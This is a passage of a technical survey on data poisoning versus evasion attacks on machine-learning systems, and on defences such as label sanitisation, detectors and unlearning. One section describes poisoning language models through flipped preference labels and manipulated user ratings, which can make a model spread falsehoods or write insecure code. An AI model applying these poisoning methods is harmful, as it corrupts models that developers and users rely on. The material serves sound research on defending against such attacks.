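Malware changes over time, so security companies keep adding recent files to their training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied how an attacker could exploit this practice. Their simulated company uses one model to classify files and another, a drift detector, to pick out the files that least resemble the training data. Analysts inspect these files, and the company adds them to the next training set.

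The company also collects files from sharing platforms, where anyone can upload. The attacker computes one perturbation that makes malware look benign and adds it to malware in an evasion attack. The attacker can also add it to harmless programs and upload them, which is a poisoning attack because the next model learns to associate the perturbation with harmless files. The company labels every file correctly, so this is clean-label poisoning, not label flipping. The attacker wants the altered harmless programs to look unusual so that the company trains on them, but wants the altered malware to look ordinary so that no analyst inspects it.

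Because the perturbation is the same in both cases, the results show roughly what poisoning adds. On a dataset of Windows programs, with a small perturbation, 77.7% of altered malware fooled the classifier without poisoning and 85.5% did so after 1,000 poisoned files were added to the training set. On Android apps, with 50 altered features, 4,000 poisoned files raised the rate from 72.1% to 87.8%. With the largest perturbations, about 99% or more fooled the classifier even without poisoning, so an attacker who can make a big enough change gains almost nothing by waiting for the company to retrain. These figures favour poisoning, since Yang and colleagues assumed that every file the company added came from the attacker.

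Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful when a drift detector was used. One type of detector compresses each file into a few numbers, then reconstructs the file from them. There wasn't enough room near the centre of the benign class to keep many similar poisoned files distinct, so the detector placed them further out. Malware with the same perturbation then looked unusual and attracted an analyst's attention.

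Spam filters have the same loop. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. Where users also supply the labels, a spammer could provide both the input and its false label by sending spam to accounts they control and marking it as legitimate.

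Frequent retraining made gradient-based evasion less effective in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. But each retraining also gives people who supply data or labels another chance to influence the model.

### Preference labels and user ratings

Language models also learn from labels that outsiders can supply. After their initial training, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. This preference label can train a reward model, which scores answers. If the prompt is x, the answers are y and z, and the scores are r(x, y) and r(x, z), the usual assumption is

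Pr(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The developer fits the scores to the recorded preferences, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. An annotator who flips a label pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Abbas and colleagues describe RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which a malicious annotator flipped labels to favour longer answers. The resulting model wrote noticeably longer answers.

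Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few flips such an attacker needs. They considered a reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the trained model only through the sum

θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + … + θ_N d_N,

where dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and θᵢ is the probability that the label favours the first. Any two sets of flips that give the same sum produce the same reward model, so the attacker can search for the cheaper one.

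Suppose length is the only feature and annotators always preferred the longer answer. The longer answer has 100 extra words in three comparisons and 300 in a fourth. Flipping the fourth label changes the sum as much as flipping the other three together. In Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, replacing several flips with one in this way saved the most flips when the reward model had few features relative to the number of comparisons. But their attacker can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, whereas a hired annotator normally controls only the comparisons they receive.

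Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the fewest flips that bring a DPO-trained model within a set distance of one the attacker has chosen. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a paper on defences, relies on how a flip changes the gradient of the loss. Let u be the scaled margin by which training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The gradient is −σ(−u)∇u with the correct label and σ(u)∇u with the flipped one. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly ∇u. If u depends linearly on the model's parameters, a common simplification, ∇u is constant. This would also let an attacker calculate the effect of each flip before training starts,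 whereas El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker had to read the current parameters in every round.

Corrupting the preference data doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the prompt was about AI and the preferred answer was negative about it in 10% of the comparisons. After DPO, both models tested preferred the negative answer in nearly all of these comparisons, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a model for making one answer more likely relative to another, even if both remain unlikely.

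Ordinary users may be able to do more than these results suggest. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the model's replies. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. The coin flip is used so that the model sometimes produces the false statement and the attacker can reward it, but not every time, because the model would then have little left to learn. A few hundred such interactions were enough to make a small open model repeat claims about an invented animal, write insecure code and spread false financial news.

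When the researchers put the false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Those rates are an upper bound for a user who must rely on what the model happens to write. The attacker's examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, which is far more than one person would contribute to a popular chatbot. Hillel and colleagues respond that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. Whether the attack would work on a commercial system also depends on how its operator selects feedback for training.

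Ratings can mislead even when each one is honest. On the LMArena website, users compare answers from two models, and their votes determine a public ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated a manipulator who submits prompts only in the language in which a favoured model ranks highest. The simulation added up to 10,000 votes, or about 10% of the dataset, by copying real results in that language, so none of the added votes had a flipped label. If developers later reuse the prompts to test new models, those tests will also favour models similar to the one the manipulator promoted.

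### What evidence would settle the question

Published incidents cannot show which kind of access is easier to get, because they are few and include only attacks that operators noticed and chose to disclose. A large email provider could compare the two attacks on the same spam filter over the same year by estimating how many altered messages reached users, how many false reports it received and how far those reports moved the filter's decision boundary. To measure the shift in the boundary, it could train one filter with the suspicious reports and another without them, then test both on messages that experts had labelled.

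Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods to determine whether an attacker computed a perturbation or found it by guessing. Investigators of label flipping would need to separate deliberate flips from honest mistakes, perhaps by checking whether groups of accounts submit the same wrong labels at the same time.

A contest could measure more directly how much money and work each attack takes. Teams would get the same budget and working hours to attack a copy of a working system, including its retraining, and could choose to alter inputs or supply false labels. The organisers would have to set several goals, because the easier attack probably depends on the goal. If teams trying to get their own file past the detector kept choosing false labels, that would be strong evidence against the view that evasion is the more practical attack. Teams trying to make the detector reject someone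 else's file would have little choice but to corrupt its training data.

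## Who can see the attack, and at what point

A flipped label stays in the training file, where anyone who compares it with its example can see that the two don't match. The inputs that the faulty model later gets wrong look ordinary because nobody has altered them. A perturbation attack leaves the training data and test scores clean, so the only evidence is the altered input.

An operator can look for an attack in four places: the training data, the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy on each class, and the inputs it receives after deployment.

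| Attack | Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy by class | Input at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips spread over all classes | Wrong labels | Often falls | Often falls | Ordinary |
| Flips in one rare class | Wrong labels | Hardly changes | Falls in that class | Ordinary |
| Backdoor planted with labels alone | Wrong labels | Falls slightly | Any fall is probably small | Carries the trigger |
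| Small perturbation | Clean | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly altered |
| Sticker or patch | Clean | Unchanged | Unchanged | Visibly altered |

The accuracy columns are reliable only if the test labels are correct. If the attacker flips truck labels to "car" before the training/test split, some trucks in the test set will be labeled "car", and a model that mistakes them for cars will be scored as correct.

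Labellers and data suppliers see the training examples, engineers see the test scores, and users may be the only people who see the inputs to the deployed model.

### What overall accuracy leaves out

Suppose the attacker's target class makes up a share β of the test set. Before the attack, the model recognises a share r of that class's members, which is its class recall, and afterwards it recognises a share r′. If accuracy on the other classes stays the same, then

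loss of overall accuracy = β(r − r′) ≤ β.

If 3% of vehicles are trucks and the model goes from recognising 90% of them to none, overall accuracy falls by only 2.7 percentage points. An engineer could easily mistake that for normal variation between training runs.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies this reasoning to a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, and describes the bound as independent of the model and the attack method. That is true for errors within the target class, but flips can also cause errors in other classes, which the bound doesn't cover.

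The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as cars and trained a small network on the result. Averaged over three runs, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as a network trained on clean labels.

Dahme gives the size of the attack as 0.5%, because the 48 flipped labels are 0.5% of all the recordings. But the training set contained only about 182 truck recordings, so the attack flipped 26% of the truck class. Both figures are correct, but the 0.5% figure makes the attack sound far more efficient than it was.

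The unchanged accuracy fits the bound, which allows any loss from zero to 2.7 points, but it is still surprising. If the clean network had recognised 90% of trucks, missing nearly all of them after the flips should have lowered accuracy by at least 2.3 points. Dahme does not report how many trucks the clean network recognised. It may have been few, since calling every recording a car would give 84.4% accuracy, only 3.2 points below the clean network's. Alternatively, the flips may have reduced errors on other vehicles by about as much as they increased errors on trucks.

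There are other reasons for caution. Flipping 192 labels instead of 96 raised the success rate only from 94.9% to 95.7%, and 192 is more trucks than the training set contained. After the 48 flips, about 134 trucks still had the right label, nearly three times as many as had the wrong one. When Perifanis and Pavlidis relabelled a similar share of circles as donuts, it had no effect. These results would make more sense if the clean network had already mistaken most trucks for cars, but Dahme reports a rate of roughly zero. The study illustrates how a rare class can fail unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence of how few flips an attacker needs.

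Reporting accuracy for each class would expose this attack at once, since the network classified almost every test truck as a car. It would not normally expose a backdoor, because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger. Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a white square on the pictures of sound that the network receives. The network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars with or without the square, so the square made no difference and per-class accuracy would have exposed this backdoor attack too.

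The label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reproduced on CIFAR-10 lowered overall accuracy by about three points, while repeated training runs typically differed by about a third of a point. That loss would be obvious in a comparison with a model trained on clean labels. But an operator who has only the corrupted labels cannot train such a model, and so has no way of knowing how accurate the network should have been.

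### Ordinary errors as cover

Spot checks find flipped labels quite easily. If 1,500 of 50,000 labels are false, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Deciding whether a wrong label is evidence of an attack is harder, because ordinary datasets also contain many wrong labels.

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched the test sets of ten widely used datasets for labelling errors. A program picked out suspicious labels, and paid workers checked them and confirmed about half. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with about 6% wrong in ImageNet's validation set and only about 0.5% in CIFAR-10's test set. If training sets have similar error rates, flipping 3% of labels would stand out in CIFAR-10 but could be mistaken for ordinary labelling errors in ImageNet.

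An inspector can learn more from which classes are mislabelled as which than from the number of errors. People tend to confuse similar classes, so a few dogs labelled "cat" would look like ordinary mistakes, while hundreds of trucks labelled "deer" would be hard to explain that way. An attacker who can choose the classes therefore has a good reason to pick two that people already confuse.

Inspectors can also miss flipped labels by checking the wrong part of the data. Someone worried about trucks might check every recording labelled "truck" and find no errors, because the flipped recordings are now labelled "car". In Dahme's experiment, the flipped recordings would make up less than 1% of the roughly 5,700 training recordings labelled "car". An inspector would need to listen to about 350 of those for a 95% chance of hearing at least one truck.

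All this assumes that a person can recognise the right answer. Few people can tell whether a row of network measurements describes an intrusion. Honest people often disagree about preference labels, so even an expert may be unable to say that a label is false.

### Programs that look for wrong labels

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a simple automatic check that finds each training example's k nearest neighbours and counts their labels. If the most common label reaches a set share of the k, the check assigns that label to the example.

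The attacker changed the label of point 7 from B to A in the toy classifier's training data. With k = 2 and a required share of 60%, the program compares 7 with 8 and 9, which are both Bs, and changes its label back. Points 8 and 9 each have one A and one B as neighbours, so they keep their labels. But with k = 3, each also has the distant point 3 as a neighbour, which makes two of its three neighbours As, so the program wrongly relabels both points as A. The choice of k matters, especially with so little data.

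Paudice and his co-authors tested the check against an attacker who tries each possible flip, retrains the model every time and keeps the flip that does the most harm. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training examples this way takes 1,810 training runs. The flips multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten digits. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the first two datasets and slightly higher on the digits.

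These conditions favoured the defender, who chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as the training set contained. Paudice and his co-authors also expected harmful flips to lie far from the decision boundary, where all the neighbours would have a different label. That depends on the model, since the most harmful flip in the toy case was the B closest to class A. They left the study of attackers who try to avoid detection to future work.

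Confident learning, which Northcutt and his co-authors used to find suspicious labels, relies on a model's predictions instead of distances. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model checks labels it was trained on. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class across the examples with that label. An example is suspicious if its probability for some other class is at least that class's average. If examples labelled "truck" have an average truck probability of 80%, a picture labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 90% is probably a truck.

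A defender can also start from a few examples that an expert has verified. For CIFAR-10, *SAGE* uses 22 such images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. It computes how similar every other training image is to these 22 and removes the image if at least half of the total similarity weight falls on the poisons. In tests with 500 poisoned images, it found at least 480 on average while removing between 769 and 995 images in all.

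*SAGE* would probably not work against label flipping, though. All the poisoned images in its tests had correct labels and slightly altered pixels. Its score depends on the pixels and ignores the label of the image being checked, so an unaltered image of a truck gets the same score whether it is labeled "truck" or "deer". To find flipped labels, a program would have to compare each label with those of similar verified examples.

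*SAGE* also cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered images and correct labels. The same study found that several automatic defences failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean reference examples were poisoned. A small, carefully checked reference set may therefore be more useful than a large one that is only assumed to be clean.

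### Where to measure similarity

Neighbour checks need a good measure of similarity, and comparing raw pixels rarely provides one, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Programs usually compare the internal features that a neural network computes from each image instead, and the obvious choice is the network the operator has just trained.

Dey and Islam found that a network trained on corrupt labels is a bad choice of features for detecting them. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, and measured how often a randomly chosen flipped image scored higher than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 50%. For a backdoor that makes the network classify dogs as cats, the result was 54.6% with the features of the network trained on the flipped labels, and 96.7% with those of DINOv2, a public image network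 trained without labels.

In a control experiment, Dey and Islam trained the first network's design on clean labels, and its features gave 99.5%. The design was therefore suitable for finding wrong labels, and the first network failed because training on flipped labels had moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats. This result also contradicts *SAGE*, which states that neighbour checks offer no advantage when attackers manipulate the labels. The checks can work very well if the features come from a network that has never seen the manipulated labels.

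The most effective check in these tests compared each image with the average features of each class. Its score is

(similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of the class on its label).

An image labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.8 to the average dog and 0.5 to the average cat scores 0.3, the difference between the two, but would score zero if it were labelled "dog". The check leaves out the least typical fifth of each class when it computes the averages, so that flipped examples distort them less.

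Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images, retrained the network and tested the backdoor again. They compared the results with those of SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the features of the poisoned network.

| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
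| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-average check did better on both backdoors and discarded far less data. To find 90% of the truck flips, it would delete 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE would delete 8,555. Checking the data, including the pass through DINOv2, added about 8% to the time needed to train once.

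Flipped labels are harder to spot when the two classes are similar. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs with cats as at least half of their nearest neighbours, so a false "cat" label on these dogs would look normal. No truck had that many deer as neighbours. They tested two more pairs with this kind of overlap, cars labelled as trucks and cats labelled as dogs, and about a quarter of the attack survived in each. The truck-to-deer backdoor was completely removed, but this may not be typical because it is their only test of a pair without such overlap.

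A good detection score didn't guarantee a safe model. On the dog-to-cat backdoor, confident learning ranked flipped images above correct ones 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the class-average check. But when each check deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-average check. The score covers the ranking of all 50,000 images, while an operator deletes only the few thousand most suspicious, and among those confident learning found about half as many flips as the class-average check.

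All these results are for CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects closely resemble the web images DINOv2 was trained on. DINOv2's features might be far less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam did not test.

### Attackers who expect a check

Many filters remove training examples that look unusual, so an attacker can try to make poisoned examples look normal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks built to pass five such filters. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. Some of the filters measured an example's distance from its class average, and another its distance from its neighbours.

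The attacks placed poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours, and kept them within the distance from the class average that the filters allowed. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters had failed against them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The first of these attacks had little effect on handwritten 1s and 7s, which are easy to tell apart.

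Koh and his co-authors let the attacker create new inputs as well as choose their labels, but someone who can only flip labels has to work with the examples already in the dataset. Flipped labels can still make one another harder to detect if they fall on similar examples. If a spammer sends 11 nearly identical emails and reports all of them as "not spam", each has ten close neighbours with the same false label, so a nearest-neighbour check with k = 10 would find no disagreement. Such clusters occur naturally in mass spam but usually not in photographs of trucks.

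Dey and Islam also tested attackers who know the check and flip only labels that it would not flag as suspicious. The class-average check then detected 1.4% of the flips for the dog-to-cat backdoor. The simpler neighbour check detected 58.5% of the same flips, although it had done worse against attackers who ignored the checks. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the class-average check but only five that passed the neighbour check.

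Hiding from either check weakened the backdoor. When the attacker hid, the backdoor worked between 14% and 24% of the time after the most suspicious 5% of images were deleted, only four or five percentage points less often than without deletion. It must therefore have worked less than 30% of the time without deletion, compared with 94.7% when the attacker made no effort to hide. A better attacker might weaken the backdoor less, since the attackers in these tests chose which labels to flip but did not recompute the whole attack around the check.

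### Why detectors of perturbed inputs fail

People usually can't see a small perturbation, but a program might detect it before the classifier's answer takes effect. Researchers proposed many such detectors in 2016 and 2017. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows its design but not its parameters, and the third knows both.

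"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Six were much less effective than believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. All ten failed against attackers who targeted them: five added no robustness, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was a second neural network, trained to tell original images from perturbed ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the perturbed images when the attacker ignored it. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If Zᵢ is the original network's score for class i, and D is the detector's output, which is positive for images it considers perturbed, the extra class gets the score

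(D + 1) · max Zᵢ.

If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra class wins with a score of 15 when D is 0.5 and loses with a score of 5 when D is −0.5. An attacker who makes the wrong digit win in the combined classifier has therefore fooled both networks, and can do this with the same gradient methods as before. The attack succeeded every time, and the detector increased the average length of the perturbations only slightly, from 2.05 to 2.31. Length here is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.

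The detectors had learned to recognise the by-products of particular attacks, which an attacker can avoid producing. Defenders of training data have a similar problem, but a flipped label is still false, and someone with good independent knowledge of the example can see that. A perturbed image doesn't have to contain anything that a person would call wrong.

### Detection compared with correct classification

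*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that works for perturbations up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that works up to ε/2. The paper uses this result to explain why detectors' reported results were often implausibly good.

A detector accepts an image x and classifies it correctly. We assume that for every image within ε of x, the detector either gives the right class or rejects the image. The attacker changes x by at most ε/2, producing x̂.

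1. If the detector accepts x̂, its answer is correct by assumption.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts. There must be at least one, because x itself is in that range.
3. The image found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it is correct too.

This classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long for a real network, but Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust by spending more computation on each answer. A claim about a detector is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier far more robust than any known one.

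Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any known, though none of the papers mentioned this. One paper claimed a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, counting rejected perturbations as successes. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half the perturbation size, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

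The argument does not rule out an efficient detector, even if the matching classifier is too slow to use. But results with mathematical guarantees, which don't depend on how good the attacks are, closely match Tramèr's prediction. The best guaranteed classifier in the comparison reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% with changes of up to 8/255.

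### Recent detectors

Researchers now often test detectors against attackers who know about them. In *USAD* (2026), for example, the attacker searches for changes that raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's measure of suspicion. Tests without such attackers give much weaker evidence of a detector's reliability. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) learned from one type of attack and also recognised several others, but recognising an unfamiliar attack is easier than resisting one designed to evade it. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the warning that detectors which look reliable in ordinary tests often fail against attackers who know about them.

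*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a detector that uses a second network to check the first one's answers. The second network starts as a copy of the first and trains on perturbed images that challenge both. In use, the system rejects an image if the second network assigns too low a probability to the first one's answer. The threshold is set to reject about 5% of unaltered images.

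Attackers who knew the whole system, and kept to the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, got past the detector with about 57% of the CIFAR-10 perturbations that had fooled the first network. When the attack limited the overall length of the change instead, about 96% got past. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, 38% got past under the limit on overall length.

The detector did substantially better than the older methods that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way, and its modest results easily pass Tramèr's plausibility check. The results also suggest that detection isn't an easy way around the problem. The most robust classifier that Bunzel listed correctly classifies 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 images without rejecting any. The tests and networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but an operator worried about perturbations would probably gain more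 from a robust classifier than from adding this detector to an ordinary one.

### Perturbations that people can see

Some perturbations are easy to see. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that made an image classifier label the image "toaster" when the patch was placed next to a banana. Stickers on a road sign are also visible to anyone who looks at the sign.

Tramèr's proof doesn't cover patch attacks, because it relies on adding distances. Two small changes to every pixel add up to a change of at most twice the size, but two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one patch of twice the area. Patches could therefore be easier to detect than faint changes across the whole picture.

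People can miss a visible attack if they do not look or do not know what to look for. A driver may take stickers on a stop sign for graffiti, and nobody may ever look at the pictures from an unattended camera. Sometimes people notice the result of an attack first. Someone who finds spam in their inbox knows that the filter has failed, but cannot tell whether the sender disguised the message or other spammers corrupted the filter's training labels.

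### Comparing the two attacks fairly

Existing studies can't show which attack is easier to notice, because they test different defenders with different tools. A fair comparison would give both attackers the same goal, such as making a traffic classifier miss 100 trucks in a month. One attacker could change only training labels, and the other only recordings made after the classifier was in use. Both would know how the defenders planned to look for them.

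Teams of inspectors would then receive many copies of the system without knowing which ones were under attack. They would have equal working time and equal access to the training data, test scores and incoming recordings. Some copies would contain only ordinary labelling mistakes, since a team that reports an attack whenever it finds a wrong label would otherwise appear to catch every attack. The organisers should include similar and dissimilar classes, because Dey and Islam's results suggest that class similarity could affect whether flips are easy to find.

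The main measure should be how many trucks the classifier has missed by the time the inspectors correctly identify the attack. Inspectors can find flipped labels before the model makes any errors, but if they miss them, every later truck is at risk. They can find a perturbation only after the attacker has used it. If most teams found the flipped labels before release but let dozens of perturbed recordings through, perturbation would be the harder attack to notice. Label flipping would be harder to notice if the flipped labels usually got past inspection and the teams traced them only after the classifier had missed most of the 100 trucks.

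## How long the harm lasts, and what removes it

Suppose a model makes a million predictions a day, and flipped labels cause it to misjudge 90% of a class that makes up 3% of its inputs. The model makes 27,000 errors a day on that class until someone repairs it, or 810,000 in 30 days. A perturbation causes at most one error per altered input. If perturbations work half the time, an attacker would have to alter 54,000 inputs every day to cause as many errors.

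In general, label flipping causes

V × β × r × T

extra errors, where V is the number of predictions per day, β is the attacked class's share of them, r is the increase in that class's error rate and T is the number of days until repair. An evasion attacker who alters n inputs and succeeds with a share s of them causes n × s errors, however long the model stays in use.

The first formula can overstate the net damage, because a model that mislabels more dogs as cats also recognises more of the real cats. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated participants jointly training a network on CIFAR-10. When 40% of them relabelled their dogs as cats, the network's recall for dogs fell by 69 percentage points, to zero. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so this should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but accuracy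 fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%. In weaker versions of the attack, recall rose for the class that received the false labels, which probably explains the difference.

The claim that flips do lasting harm is mostly about T, but both faults and vulnerabilities can last. A fault makes the model err on unaltered inputs, and it does harm every day until the model changes. A vulnerability does harm only when an attacker uses it. Label flipping usually creates a fault, while an adversarial perturbation exploits a vulnerability that existed before the attack and remains afterwards. An attacker can also use false labels to add a vulnerability, called a backdoor.

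### When poisoning stops before training does

The best evidence that a fault can fade comes from the same simulation. Tolpegin and colleagues divided the training images evenly among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants to train the shared model on their own data, then averaged their results. Five of the 50 were malicious and relabelled all their images of one class as another.

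In one test, the malicious participants took part only in the first 75 rounds. Recall for the attacked class dropped during those rounds, recovered soon after they ended, and finished at roughly the level of an unattacked model. A few runs on CIFAR-10 took an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

In another test, the malicious participants joined only after round 75. The outcome depended heavily on whether the server happened to pick one of them for the last round. The table shows the final recall for the attacked class, averaged over ten runs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

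| Dataset | False label | Only honest participants in last round | At least one malicious participant in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane as bird | 82.5% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Car as truck | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog as cat | 73.1% | 57.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trousers as dress | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Coat as shirt | 89.6% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shirt as T-shirt | 73.2% | 49.8% |

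The average difference was 12.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 on Fashion-MNIST. If an attacker controls five of the 50 participants and the server picks five at random for the last round, there is about a 42% chance that at least one malicious participant takes part and leaves this kind of fault in the finished model.

Recall recovered because the 45 honest participants kept supplying correctly labelled images of the attacked class. When a round had three or four fewer malicious participants than the one before, recall could rise by 40 to 60 points.

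A company that trains on a single file of labels has no such correction. The false labels stay in the file, and the model trains on them in every pass through the data. The simulation is therefore consistent with the claim that flips do lasting harm. But the model's parameters recovered quickly once the false labels stopped arriving, which suggests that the harm often lasts because the data stays corrupted.

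### Retraining with some of the bad labels still in place

An operator who discovers false labels can correct or delete them and train a new model from scratch. This removes the fault if the operator finds all of them, but the new model will learn from any that remain.

When the right label is known, correcting a false one is better than deleting the example. Suppose an attacker relabels both 7 and 8 as A in the toy classifier's training data. Class A then has a mean of 4.2, class B contains only 9, and the threshold moves from 5 to 6.6. The operator finds the false label on 7 but not the one on 8. Correcting the label on 7 and retraining lowers the threshold to 5.75, while deleting that example lowers it only to 6.25. Even deleting both examples would leave the threshold at 5.5, because class B would have lost two genuine members.

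*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem on real images. One of its attacks changes only labels, giving half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs, the other class's label. On CIFAR-10 this creates 5,000 false labels, or 10% of the training set. Half of the images labelled "cat" are then dogs, and vice versa, so the labels no longer distinguish the two animals.

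If the operator finds a share α of the false labels and deletes those images, the share of wrong labels among the remaining cats and dogs is

(1 − α) / (2 − α).

If an attacker has flipped half the labels in a training set, finding and deleting 80% of the flipped examples leaves one in six of the remaining labels wrong, and deleting half of them leaves one in three wrong. Correcting those labels instead would leave (1 − α)/2 of all labels wrong, where α is the fraction of flipped labels found. That is 10% when α is 80% and 25% when α is 50%.

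Goel and colleagues also tested an ordinary backdoor, with a small white patch as its trigger. They report that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining could fail to remove the effects even if the operator had found 80% of the manipulated examples. For a backdoor on CIFAR-10, this would leave 100 of the original 500 poisoned images. Few or no correctly labelled images carry the trigger, so there is little or nothing in the remaining data to counteract those 100. When cat and dog labels are flipped, thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs remain to counteract the flipped ones.

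In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and assumed that the operator had found between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. They scored each repair by how many triggered test images the model classified correctly, with 100% meaning as many as after retraining without any poison. Retraining without the images that had been found scored only 41% on average, compared with 18% for doing nothing.

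Operators may also learn of an attack from a wrong answer, without knowing which training examples caused it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, started from one such error and estimated which training examples contributed to it. They compared several ways of removing the suspected examples. Retraining and continued training worked well even when many of those examples were clean, but two faster methods considerably reduced the model's accuracy. The study tested attacks that alter images, so it is unclear how well the approach would trace an attack that only flips labels.

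### Unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of chosen examples from an existing model. They developed most of these methods for privacy, to comply with requests to delete someone's data. The usual aim is a model that is statistically close to one retrained without the examples. A common definition requires that for any set of possible models S,

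Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers (ε here has nothing to do with the perturbation budget). If retraining leaves a fault in place because some bad labels are still in the data, a method that imitates retraining perfectly will leave it there too. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point, that retraining is no longer the standard to aim for when some of the manipulated data are unknown.

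In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) tested many unlearning methods in an easier case, where the operator has found every poisoned example. They flipped 2,500 or 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels by swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as airplanes and trucks. In a separate test, they added a small patch to 5,000 images and relabelled them all as one class. They counted a repair as successful if the model stayed accurate on ordinary test images and stopped giving the false labels or responding to the patch.

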